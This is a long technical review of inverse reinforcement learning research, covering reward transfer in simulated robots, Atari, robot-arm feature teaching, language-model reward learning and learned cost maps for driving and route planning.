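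In the next experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. A policy copied with GAIL scored −29.9, and the version of adversarial IRL that evaluates whole trajectories scored about −41, whether or not its reward could depend on the action.

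In the hardest test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. This policy scored an average of 130.3 over five runs, compared with −58.8 for GAIL's copied policy and about −44 for the whole-trajectory method. State-action AIRL also failed to move the ant forwards.

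This is good evidence that the learned reward captured something about the goal that copying did not. But the score with the learned reward was only about 41% of the 315.5 that a policy reached when it trained on the true reward with the same damaged body.

Making the reward depend only on the state lowered scores in ordinary imitation tests, where the reward didn't have to transfer to a changed robot or environment. With 50 demonstrations, state-only AIRL scored 892 on a simulated running "half-cheetah", against 1,840 for AIRL with actions. The scores were closer on the undamaged ant, at 1,089 and 1,239.

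In the maze and ant experiments, the reward term g was linear, according to the appendix. Only the shaping term h, which AIRL discards before transfer, was a neural network, with two layers of 32 units. The reward transferred to the damaged ant was therefore a weighted sum of the simulator's state variables. The result supports separating the reward from the shaping, and it shows that a linear reward can work without hand-crafted features when the state variables happen to be suitable, but it provides little evidence about deep rewards. The rival methods used two-layer networks as their discriminators, so some of their poor transfer may come from having a more flexible reward.

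### Testing AIRL under changed gravity

AIRL did much worse in a later transfer test. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) learned rewards for four simulated bodies under normal gravity, then used those rewards to train new policies under gravity that varied from roughly half to nearly twice the normal strength. They compared AIRL and several GAIL variants with their own method, DARL.

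Their main measure is *reward consistency*. After each policy update, they check whether the policy's learned reward and true reward moved in the same direction. The score is the share of updates where this happens, so a learned reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

| Simulated body | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state and action | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
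| Half-cheetah | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

On the half-cheetah, AIRL's state-only reward pointed the wrong way on most updates. Policies trained on the AIRL rewards failed to learn the tasks.

Luo and colleagues blame reward shaping for part of this and forgetting for the rest. A discriminator trains against the current policy, which improves over time, so by the end its training data has not included poor behaviour for a long time. To demonstrate this, they saved GAIL's discriminator every five rounds on the half-cheetah and used the saved copies to score data from a policy at different stages of learning. Early copies identified poor behaviour well, but the final ones gave it a higher reward than good behaviour. A new policy always starts out behaving poorly, so the final discriminator would mislead it from the first update.

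This is close to what happened with the almonds, and Fu and colleagues had noticed it too. They mixed in policy samples from the previous 20 rounds to reduce forgetting. DARL goes further and averages about 100 discriminators saved throughout training. To reduce shaping, it also passes the state and action through encoders trained to discard information that predicts the next state. Without the encoders, the reward still worked under the original gravity but was useless after gravity changed, as the theory of shaping would suggest. If this filtering is too strong, it also removes useful information.

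Policies trained on DARL's reward came close to those trained on the true reward and sometimes learned faster. DARL's network takes both state and action as input, so a network reward can transfer without being restricted to state alone, at least in simulation. The evidence against AIRL is less clear, because Luo and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method, took its reward from the final discriminator, and changed gravity instead of the body. Their results don't refute the ant experiment, but they make it hard to treat that experiment as typical.

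### Video games from pixels

The state of all these robots and simulated bodies is a short list of numbers that already describe the situation, whereas the state of a video game is a picture. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) adapted AIRL to video games. After the usual preprocessing, the state of an Atari game is four small greyscale frames, or 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for one of the more complicated simulated bodies. Game rewards also tend to change abruptly. For example, a shot scores if it hits its target but not if it misses by one pixel.

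Tucker and colleagues tested the method on Catcher, in which a paddle has to catch falling blocks, and Enduro, an Atari racing game. They gave it eight games played by an expert policy. On Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points, while AIRL with convolutional networks and no other important changes scored zero, the same as random play.

They then normalised the reward after each update, trained the discriminator on a larger set of recent policy samples, and in some versions gave the discriminator a compressed picture from an autoencoder. The best versions came close to the expert on Catcher. On Enduro they scored some points but stayed far below the expert. The policy accelerated and kept to the road but hadn't learned to avoid other cars.

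To look for overfitting, Tucker and colleagues showed the discriminator new games by the same expert. A discriminator that had learned what expert play looks like should by then mistake about half of them for the policy's. Theirs mistook more than half, so it had partly memorised the eight games it was trained on. Larger training sets reduced the overfitting, and on Enduro compression reduced it even more. The discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 compressed frames than with about 16,000 raw ones. But the size of the training set affected the policy's score more than compression did, so memorising the expert's games can't be the only difficulty.

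The autoencoder still required some manual engineering. Standard designs often failed to capture the ball in Pong, because they tend to neglect small objects. Tucker and colleagues designed one that sorts pixels into a few classes, which suits games drawn in a few flat colours. This design drew on their knowledge of how such games look, though they didn't choose features for any one game. They collected its training images by random play, which seldom reaches the later parts of a game.

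They report only how well the policy trained alongside the reward played, so even the good Catcher result doesn't show whether the reward can be reused. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes their Atari results as a failure despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. It proposes getting more information from people instead, through demonstrations ranked roughly from worst to best. Unlike a set of equally good games, a ranking shows which differences between games matter.

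### Discriminators that recognise the scene

Pixel inputs include many details that an engineer would have left out of a feature list. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show how these details break adversarial training. Their simulated robot arms learned tasks such as lifting and stacking blocks from 100 human demonstrations, using 64 by 64 camera images and joint and force readings. They used GAIL's discriminator as the reward, so they too report the policy's performance, not how well a finished reward works when reused. Their explanation of this failure should apply to any reward learned by distinguishing an expert's images from a policy's.

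For example, suppose the gripper touches the block in 95% of expert images and 5% of the policy's. The best discriminator based on contact alone then assigns a probability of 0.95 that an image with contact is the expert's. With the reward −log(1 − D) that Żołna and colleagues use, contact earns 3.00 and no contact earns 0.05. Once the policy touches the block in 80% of its images, contact earns 0.78 and no contact 0.22. The difference between the two rewards, which the policy learns from, has shrunk from 2.94 to 0.56 because the policy has improved.

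A detail the policy can't change, such as a spare block's starting position, remains equally informative to the discriminator throughout training. If the discriminator relies on it, the policy gets a low reward whatever it does.

To test this, Żołna and colleagues added two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task. Their stronger GAIL baseline, which ends episodes early so that the discriminator sees less of the policy's successful behaviour, scored about 165 out of 200 without the extra blocks and about 30 with them. Its discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. On 25 new demonstrations, it classified the human's behaviour as the policy's. The baseline did much better when they started training episodes from the demonstrated block positions, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the human from the policy.

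Changing the colour of the gripper between the demonstrations and the robot's own practice also hurt the baseline. More demonstrations wouldn't fix that, because the colour would still identify the expert every time. General methods against overfitting don't solve it either. Żołna and colleagues randomly distorted the images in all their main experiments, and the baseline still failed. A discriminator also has to locate blocks, since the position of the red one matters.

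TRAIL trains the discriminator to ignore irrelevant details, using example images that differ only in those details. The first ten frames of each episode work well because the arm has hardly begun to move and nothing in them shows skill. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the policy's, it must be using irrelevant details, and training penalizes this. TRAIL scored about 180 on lifting with the extra blocks, but only about 10 without the random image distortions.

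TRAIL requires someone to supply images in which none of the relevant features appear, instead of listing those features by hand. This is much easier for block lifting than for driving, where the first seconds of a recording already contain good and bad driving.

Żołna and colleagues also tried a cruder remedy, giving a very small discriminator the output of an untrained, random vision network. It beat the stronger baseline on the task with extra blocks but did not beat TRAIL. This less capable reward did better than the baseline because random features make it harder to pick out the exact scene, which is the wrong basis for a reward.

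Later work has continued to address the problem. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same failure in causal terms and penalises the discriminator for relying on features whose connection with expert behaviour is unstable. IRL from images has remained a small research area, though. Of the recent papers in Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's 2025 survey, only four from after 2020 count as IRL, and one of those learns from video. They also say that interest in IRL has fluctuated over the years.

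### Rewards for text

It is hard to write a complete list of features for good writing. A program can count spelling errors or measure sentence length, but these features don't show whether an answer is helpful. Language models therefore usually learn from other signals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that programs can check answers for only a limited set of tasks, and that people's judgements of which of two answers is better are noisy and expensive to collect. Examples of good answers are a third source, and learning a reward from them is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

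Text, unlike robotics, has simple, known dynamics, because adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text. Kim and colleagues' theorem for the maximum entropy model therefore implies that unlimited demonstrations would determine the total reward of each answer to a question, up to a constant, but not how to divide that total among the steps. For example, a reward that subtracts one point at the line where a sign error occurs gives the same totals as one that subtracts the point at the end of every answer containing the error.

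Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't help with language models, because the state is the whole text so far, including the latest action. Fu and colleagues' condition on the dynamics isn't met either, because no text leads in one step to both a short answer and a longer one.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) takes its demonstrations from language models. The researchers train small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a known reward that favours less toxic but still relevant text. They then use the models' outputs to try to recover a reward that separates toxic from non-toxic text, and use that reward to fine-tune a model that has not had the training to reduce toxicity. Few experiments on robots or games have both a known reward to recover and a test of reusing the recovered one.

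To learn this reward, the researchers freeze the pre-trained network and train only a linear layer on top. The reward is therefore linear in its features, like the one for Pittsburgh's taxis, but the features come from the network's earlier training on text instead of being written by hand. IRL uses the demonstrations only to set the weights on those features.

Another way to reuse a reward is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N answers and the one with the highest reward is selected. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Sun and van der Schaar showed that a classifier trained by IRL on expert demonstrations works well for this. Best-of-N sampling is a less demanding test than re-optimisation because the reward only has to rank answers that an existing model produces, whereas a policy trained on the reward will move towards any strange answer that happens to score highly.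 A reward that is right only locally, like the one for pouring almonds, could therefore work well for selecting answers but badly for training a policy.

### Learning to reason from worked answers

The most recent work on language models applies IRL to reasoning, where the usual approach relies on a program that checks the final answer. *Escaping the Verifier* addresses questions that have expert answers but no such program. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy and a critic together. The policy reasons step by step before answering, and the critic also reasons before trying to tell the policy's answers from the expert's.

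This is GAIL's setup with language models as both policy and critic, and its main product is the policy. The critic trains against a policy that keeps changing, so it could suffer the forgetting that Luo and colleagues measured on the half-cheetah. A critic that can reason may forget less than a small network trained from scratch, because it starts with some ability to recognize bad answers. This is a guess that could be tested by using the finished critic to train a new model.

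*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a learned reward as its main result. Its method, R-AIRL, adapts AIRL to written reasoning and learns the reward from expert solutions without labels for individual steps. The reward can be sparse, given at intervals, or dense. The paper then reuses it to train a model on its own attempts, choose among several answers, and locate the step where a solution goes wrong.

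Locating the error is the most demanding use of the demonstrations, because they don't determine how the reward is divided among the steps. If the learned reward does fall at the faulty step, this is partly because the network and the way it was set up happened to favor that division. Choosing among answers requires only each answer's total reward, which the demonstrations can in principle determine.

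For some kinds of text, a short feature list does exist. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, study polite feedback, such as what to say about a friend's bad cake. They place their work in the same line as *Insights from the Inverse* and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which look for the objectives implicit in what people write. But they take their reward from psychology instead of learning a network. The probability of saying u is proportional to

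exp(α(ω₁ · informativeness + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · how the speaker comes across)),

so it is a linear reward with three features inside the same kind of choice model as maximum entropy IRL. Earlier researchers had fitted this model to people, who tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing" when they want to be both honest and kind.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of language models from several companies. On held-out choices, the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. The weights also moved in the expected direction when a model was instructed to be informative or kind.

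The drawback is that the task is very narrow. Each model chose among eight set phrases to convey a rating of one to five stars, and psychologists had already worked out which considerations matter. The weights describe the models and were not used to train any. Nobody has a comparable list of considerations for a mathematical proof or a helpful answer to an open question, so the work on reasoning starts from a neural network instead of hand-crafted features.

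## Direct comparisons with taught and pre-trained features

A person can show a robot arm what "too close to the laptop" means without writing a formula for it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method in which a person teaches the robot one feature at a time and the robot then learns how much each feature matters. In ordinary deep IRL, demonstrations have to convey both the features and their importance at once. If someone demonstrates carrying a cup around a laptop, the robot could conclude that the cup should stay away from the laptop, that it should stay upright, or that curved paths are good. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method and compared it with deep IRL on a real arm.

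### Feature traces

A person teaches a feature by moving the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. The recorded movement is a *feature trace*. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the gripper directly above the laptop and pulls it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this at other heights and in other directions. This avoids asking people to assign a number to each state, which they do unreliably.

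A network with two layers of 64 units computes the feature's value φ(s). Every state in a trace should have a higher value than every later state, and the network's current values give a probability for each such ordering:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

The loss is the sum of −log P over all ordered pairs, where P is the predicted probability of the correct ordering. Suppose a trace has three states and the untrained network gives them values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The correct orderings then have probabilities of 0.43 (first above second), 0.52 (first above third) and 0.60 (second above third). For each pair, training pushes the value of the state that should rank higher up and the other value down, both with a strength of one minus P. The net push is +1.05 on the first state, −0.17 on the second and −0.88 on the third. A typical trace of 31 states contains 465 pairs, so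 ten short movements, with one trace each, give 4,650.

Each of these pairs comes from a single trace, so the network could let one trace run from 5 to 4 and another from 1 to 0. To prevent this, a second loss term compares the starts of different traces, and their ends, and penalises the network unless it gives each state in a pair a one-half probability of having the higher value. Ten traces yield only 90 of these cross-trace pairs, so Bobu and colleagues repeat them in the data and multiply their loss by 10. A teacher who can't start at the feature's highest value or finish at its lowest can enter percentages instead.

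Traces determine the order of states along a feature but not the spacing between their values. The network can learn from them that 10 cm from the laptop is closer than 20 cm, but not how much more it should matter. The spacing depends on the loss, the network and how the person happened to move, and it affects how a weighted sum trades one feature against another. This did little harm to simple features, and four traces were enough to learn height above the table and closeness to the laptop.

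The engineer still had to choose the inputs. A full description of the scene took 97 numbers, which Bobu and colleagues cut to 27 coordinates for the joints and objects and nine numbers for the gripper's orientation. Even with these 36 numbers, the network picked up spurious features, and two of the six features they tested became much worse, so they trained each feature on either positions or orientation alone. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right about 85% of the time.

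### The comparison with deep IRL

In the first set of tests, the robot already had formulas for two features but not for a third. The missing feature was closeness to a laptop, height above the table, or closeness to a person. The true reward gave a weight of 10 to both the missing feature and one known feature. It gave a weight of 0 to the other known feature, the angle of the cup, which served as a distractor.

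The robot uses the person's push to detect a missing feature. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the person's push was much less efficient than that, it was probably about something outside those features, and the robot asks for traces. After learning the new feature, it uses the original push to set the weight.

The baseline was maximum entropy IRL with a network of two 128-unit layers. The network reduced the 27 coordinates to one number, and a last layer combined that number with the known features. This architecture can express the true reward if the number represents the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues chose varied demonstrations for it, some about the missing feature and some about the trade-off. Ten demonstrations contained about 610 states, compared with about 310 in ten traces.

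In the second set of tests, the robot started with no features, and the true reward combined one, two or three features equally. The baseline received only the 27 coordinates and up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The method using taught features received up to ten traces per feature, plus one, two or three demonstrations for learning the weights. In the largest test, the baseline received about 1,920 states, compared with 1,120 for the method using taught features.

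Bobu and colleagues used three measures:

- *Reward error* is the mean squared difference between the learned and true rewards over 10,000 random states within the arm's reach, after rescaling both rewards to run from 0 to 1.
- *Behaviour* is the true reward of paths planned with the learned reward, for 100 pairs of start and goal.
- *Likelihood* is the probability that the learned reward gives to 100 paths that are optimal for the true one.

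The table gives their main tests. F compares the difference between methods with the remaining scatter, and every significant difference favours taught features.

| Robot's starting features | Features taught by | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing | expert | reward error | F = 335.5, p < 0.0001 |
| One missing | expert | behaviour | F = 15.0, p = 0.0001 |
| One missing | novices | reward error | F = 41.2, p < 0.0001 |
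| None | expert | reward error | F = 148.8, p < 0.0001 |
| None | expert | behaviour, all three tasks | not significant |
| None | expert | behaviour, two harder tasks | F = 5.7, p = 0.0097 |
| None | novices | reward error | not significant |

When one feature was missing, the reward error of the method with taught features fell steadily as the expert gave more traces. The baseline's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received. The optimal paths were also more likely under the rewards with taught features. The baseline did well only when the whole reward was height above the table. With enough demonstrations, it learned that reward and matched the method with taught features on behaviour and likelihood.

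Behaviour improved much less than reward error did. Judging by the F-values with one feature missing, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error, after allowing for task and amount of data, but only about 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. Part of this difference may come from start and goal pairs that are easy under either reward. It also makes sense because very different rewards can still produce the same path.

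The behaviour result without any starting features is even weaker. It became significant only after Bobu and colleagues saw that the methods tied on the single-feature task and dropped that task. The printed F-value also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017, not the reported 0.0097.

### Features taught by novices

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people with technical backgrounds but no experience of the method. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others.

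The participants' features were far more accurate than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Several participants said they knew what they wanted to show but found it frustrating to do with a mouse.

When only one feature was missing, the novices' features led to a better reward than the baseline learned, even though the baseline used an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. That advantage disappeared when novices taught all the features. In the first case, the known features were exact formulas and only one feature was noisy, while the second combined the errors of up to three. Bobu and colleagues suggest that people would teach better with a real robot arm.

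The experimenters also told participants which features to teach. A user at home would first have to work out which feature the robot was missing, and it might be one like comfort, which has no obvious path from strong to weak.

### What the comparison favoured

The true reward was always a weighted sum of features that the robot already had or that the person taught. The feature-based method also fits a weighted sum, so it had the right form from the start. If the robot's owner minded the laptop only when the cup was full, separate weights for the two features could not capture that preference, just as they cannot for slope and grass. The method would allow a nonlinear combination, but Bobu and colleagues kept the linear one to limit the number of parameters. Their results are good evidence for taught features when someone knows the right features and the reward combines them in a simple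 way.

The two methods also received different information. Good demonstrations go around the laptop, so they reveal little about how bad it is to be above it, while a trace starts there. Reward error is averaged over all the positions within reach, including many that no sensible path enters, so it favours the method whose data cover those positions. Bobu and colleagues reasonably count this coverage as a benefit of traces. But this means some of the gap comes from asking people for more useful data, and the gap would shrink if a reward network could also train on the traces.

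Bobu and colleagues also tried a linear reward on up to ten random features, each computed by an untrained network. It did worse than the deep baseline, so having a short list of features was not enough by itself.

The baseline may have been weaker than it could have been. Its listed settings include weight decay but neither of the penalties that Finn and colleagues added, one of which their simulated robot needed to insert a peg. It also compared each demonstration with a single planned path, a crude approximation of the partition function. The feature-based method used the same shortcut when it learned weights from demonstrations, but it had at most three weights to fit, so errors in the estimate could do less harm.

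Most of the repetitions used to compute the very small p-values draw new subsets from the same pool of recordings, which were made by someone who knew the algorithm, so the p-values don't show that the result holds for other teachers.

### Features whose importance depends on context

The distance to a stove matters only when the stove is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) handles this with *calibrated features*. For each ordinary feature, a small network takes the feature's value and the whole state and returns an adjusted value. When the stove is off, the adjusted value should be the same at every distance. The reward can remain a weighted sum because each calibrated feature already includes the interaction between the original feature and the rest of the state.

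The person teaches the adjustment by comparing pairs of states. For each pair, they judge in which state the robot better respects one named feature, or say there is no difference. The training loss is the same kind as for traces. The weights come from further comparisons, in which the person chooses the state they prefer overall. These experiments used no demonstrations, but a method that learns from demonstrations could also use the features.

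In simulated tabletop tasks, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as networks trained jointly on several preferences. With only five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. Both approaches had first received the same number of training questions, 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when three did. The reduction therefore comes in learning each new preference, and it matters most when several people or tasks share the same features. The advantage narrowed when all three features depended on context. The simulated true rewards were again weighted sums, this time of calibrated features.

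Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also had 12 people teach their own preferences. Participants' ratings improved with more questions but levelled off between 50 and 100. Six of the 12 had roughly the same preference for how far a robot should keep a sharp utensil from a person, and the other six described five variations. A formula written by one engineer would suit only some of them, but the engineer still has to provide the distance feature that participants adjust.

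### Adding a learned feature to written ones

An engineer who suspects that a feature list is incomplete can keep it and have a network learn additional features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, did this in a driving simulator with four hand-written features: staying in a lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units supplied a fifth feature, and the reward was a weighted sum of all five. They also learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations.

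Each of 15 drivers chose between two trajectories 100 times. Katz and colleagues used 70 of those choices to train the network and 30 to select the best training runs. They tested the rewards on 75 further choices. The extra feature improved prediction for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four hand-crafted features already predicted best.

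With the hand-crafted features alone, the best trajectory was almost identical for all but one driver. Adding the learned feature made the trajectories vary from driver to driver, and all but one stayed on the road without a collision. The failed trajectory belonged to the driver for whom the learned feature had not improved accuracy.

The learned feature was a mixture of heading, speed and collision avoidance, much of which the hand-crafted features already covered. For the driver Katz and colleagues examined most closely, it also favoured being alongside the other car, in the lane to its left. It couldn't distinguish being ahead of that car from being behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two. The feature favoured being ahead once Katz and colleagues added an input that showed whether the cars were drawing apart, so choosing inputs for a small network is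 still a form of feature design.

The human effort here consists of writing four formulas and answering 100 questions per driver. Katz and colleagues don't compare this with a reward made only of learned features, so it is unknown how much data the formulas save. They suspect that such a reward might work well but need too much data. They also based their questions on the written features, so the trajectories offered differed mainly in ways the engineer had already thought of.

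### Starting from a hand-made cost map

An engineer's cost function that isn't good enough to use alone can also be a useful starting point. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) first trained a convolutional network to reproduce a hand-made map of driving costs, then refined the network on demonstrations with deep maximum entropy IRL.

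The first stage uses a hand-made map to give the network a target for every location. Without it, the network would get no direct training on places that neither the demonstrators nor the model's predicted paths visit, because the difference in visits there is zero. A program computes the map from the laser scans, so nobody has to label anything.

The manual rule marked a cell as an obstacle if the laser points in it covered too large a range of heights. It therefore blocked slopes and underpasses that a vehicle can cross, and it could miss stairs. After refinement on the demonstrations, the network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. The demonstrations could correct the manual map because it was only a starting point, whereas they can't correct a fixed list of features.

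| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations | Distance from the demonstrated paths |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Network, random start | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Network, pre-trained on the manual map | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Lower is better in both columns. Learning itself accounted for most of the improvement in likelihood, and pre-training added little. Pre-training had a clearer effect on how closely the predicted paths matched the demonstrated ones. The pre-trained network also made fewer dangerous mistakes in which it classified artificial collision paths as passable.

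Pre-training didn't eliminate errors in places the demonstrations never reached. All the learned maps, including the pre-trained one, showed extra obstacles beyond about 13 metres, the length of the demonstrated paths. The refinement stage apparently overwrote some of what the network had learned about distant ground.

This approach requires an engineer to write a whole cost function, which takes more work than listing features, although many robotics groups will already have one. Both networks learned from the same 25,000 driving demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how many fewer a network could need with a good starting point.

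### Language models that choose the inputs

An instruction in ordinary language can narrow down what a demonstration means. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model GPT-4o uses the instruction and a description of the robot's 19 state variables to mark the variables that matter, which in this example are the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

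Training then discourages the reward from depending on anything else. If m_j is 1 for a relevant variable and 0 for an irrelevant one, the loss is

L = L_IRL + λ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to variable j. The reward network also receives the instruction, so one network can serve many preferences. An engineer still has to describe the variables, but no longer writes a formula for distance, which the network works out from the coordinates.

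For the laptop instruction, the marks rule out a reward that depends on where the person is standing. They still allow one that depends only on the gripper's height, because the gripper's position is relevant, so the demonstrations are needed to determine whether that reward is correct.

Hwang and colleagues compared their method with the same network trained on the same demonstrations and instructions but without the marks. This is a cleaner test than the one for feature traces, since both versions learn from the same human input. They measured how often the learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. The method generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, and the unmarked version needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match it.

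Setting the unmarked variables to zero worked well with perfect marks but poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect ones, since wrongly excluding a variable permanently removes information the reward needs. With the penalty, the network can still use that variable if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away". To clarify them, Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and asked it to explain the difference. Its answers included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, in a test with only six simple preferences. Clarifying the instruction first raised the share of marked variables that were relevant from 53% to 71%. With clear instructions, the share was 79%, and the model missed no relevant variable.

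On a real robot arm, Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories and measured how much true reward the choice lost. The loss was 45% lower with GPT-4o's marks than with no marks, and 59% lower with perfect marks. The simulated preferences were again weighted sums, with a weight of −1, 0 or 1 on each of five features. Such rewards suit a method that sorts variables into relevant and irrelevant, but the method would help less for a person who cares a little about everything.

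Language models can also do more of the engineer's work than selecting inputs. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues point to a method by Peng and colleagues in which a language model writes features as code. This method could supply the ordinary features that calibration needs. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues have a language model write the entire reward as code from expert trajectories. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a person supplies only a description of the task, and a reward network learns from a vision-language model's ratings of the agent's behaviour. This removes the need for demonstrations, but the reward depends on how accurately the vision-language model rates the behaviour.

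## Evidence from driving, route planning and shipping

Bobu and colleagues could score their robot arm's learned reward against the true one because they had written the true one themselves. Researchers have no true reward for how people drive cars or steer ships, only records, often very large, of where they went. Field studies therefore test whether a learned reward predicts trips held out of training, and whether a planner using it finds sensible routes.

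### Cost maps for a vehicle on footpaths

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) applied deep maximum entropy IRL, previously tested in grid worlds, to the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified electric golf cart with two laser scanners. The researchers extracted over 25,000 demonstrations, each about 15 metres long, from more than 120 km of driving.

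They sorted the laser points into a grid of 10,000 cells, each 25 cm across. For each cell, they recorded the mean height of the points, the variance of their height, and whether any scan had reached the cell. A convolutional network turns this grid into a cost for every cell, and training uses the same difference in visits as in the grid worlds.

Someone still had to choose the three statistics that the network receives for each cell, although Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the input as raw sensor measurements. Their hand-made cost function, which their research vehicles were already using, relies on the same information. It marks cells with a large height variance as obstacles, treats cells without laser points as unknown, and widens each obstacle by the radius of the vehicle. The network's advantage over this function was that it could combine the three statistics freely, including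 those of neighbouring cells.

The experiments compared three networks. The standard network is a plain stack of convolutional layers. The pooling network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which helps where laser points are sparse but loses exact positions. The multi-scale network runs a pooled and an unpooled branch side by side. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

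| Measure | Hand-made cost | Standard network | Pooling network | Multi-scale network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of test paths | 78.13 | 69.35 | 69.73 | 65.39 |
| Distance from the driven paths | 0.284 | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.200 |
| Passable paths wrongly rejected | 44.1% | 47.1% | 100% | 20.6% |
| Same, with one scanner tilted by 1° | 97.1% | not reported | not reported | 52.5% |

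For the last two rows, the researchers drew artificial paths that run into obstacles, set a cost limit strict enough to exclude all of them, and counted how many real, collision-free paths the same limit rejected. All three networks predicted the drivers better than the hand-made cost did, but only the multi-scale network also rejected fewer real paths. The pooling network rejected every real path. Wulfmeier and colleagues say it was often easy to exclude more than 95% of the collision paths, but that excluding the last few sharply increased the number of real paths rejected. A network that predicts well on average can therefore still make a few dangerous errors, and a planner searching for low-cost paths may well find them.

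The tilted scanner makes flat ground look uneven, more so with distance, so the hand-made rule blocks nearly everything. The multi-scale network still accepted about half of the passable paths. It had apparently trained on recordings with the same tilt, in which people drove straight through the false obstacles. Training on such recordings can help when nobody has noticed a fault, but this result doesn't show what happens if a scanner slips after training.

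The test paths may also have been easier than new ones. The 25,000 demonstrations add up to about 375 km, three times the distance driven, because they overlap. The researchers put a random 5% of them in the test set, so many test paths probably overlap with training paths.

They argue that only a large parametric model could handle this much data and such complex surroundings. They didn't train a linear reward on the same three inputs, though, so the study shows that learning beat one carefully made cost function but not how much of the improvement required a network. The journal version, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), adds the small-world benchmarks and the pre-training on a hand-made map that Wulfmeier and colleagues had introduced separately.

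All the learned maps were blurred around obstacles, because people mostly drive down the middle of a path and the data contain little about its edges. Off-road driving has the same problem, and mistakes there are more serious. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, point out that deep cost maps tend to make confident mistakes and that researchers rarely test them on a moving vehicle. A single cost per cell can't distinguish ground known to be bad from unfamiliar ground, but their cost functions also estimate their own uncertainty. In tests on real hardware, changing the risk tolerance changed how the vehicle behaved near slopes and tall grass.

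### A linear reward and a network in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) made the comparison that the Milton Keynes work lacked. They trained linear and neural network rewards for road routes on the same trips, with the same inputs and planners. Their road graph has 200 million states, and their data include about 110 million training routes. Most of the comparisons cover nine metropolitan areas, including Bekasi and Syracuse, with 360,000 trips for validation.

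The inputs are engineered features: predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. Every reward starts from an existing hand-tuned cost, which is the predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Training then adjusts one of these:

- a linear reward, with 3,900 parameters across the whole world;
- a network with two hidden layers of 18 units, with 144,000 parameters;
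- a separate number for every road segment, 360 million in all, with a penalty that pulls each one towards zero unless the trips justify it.

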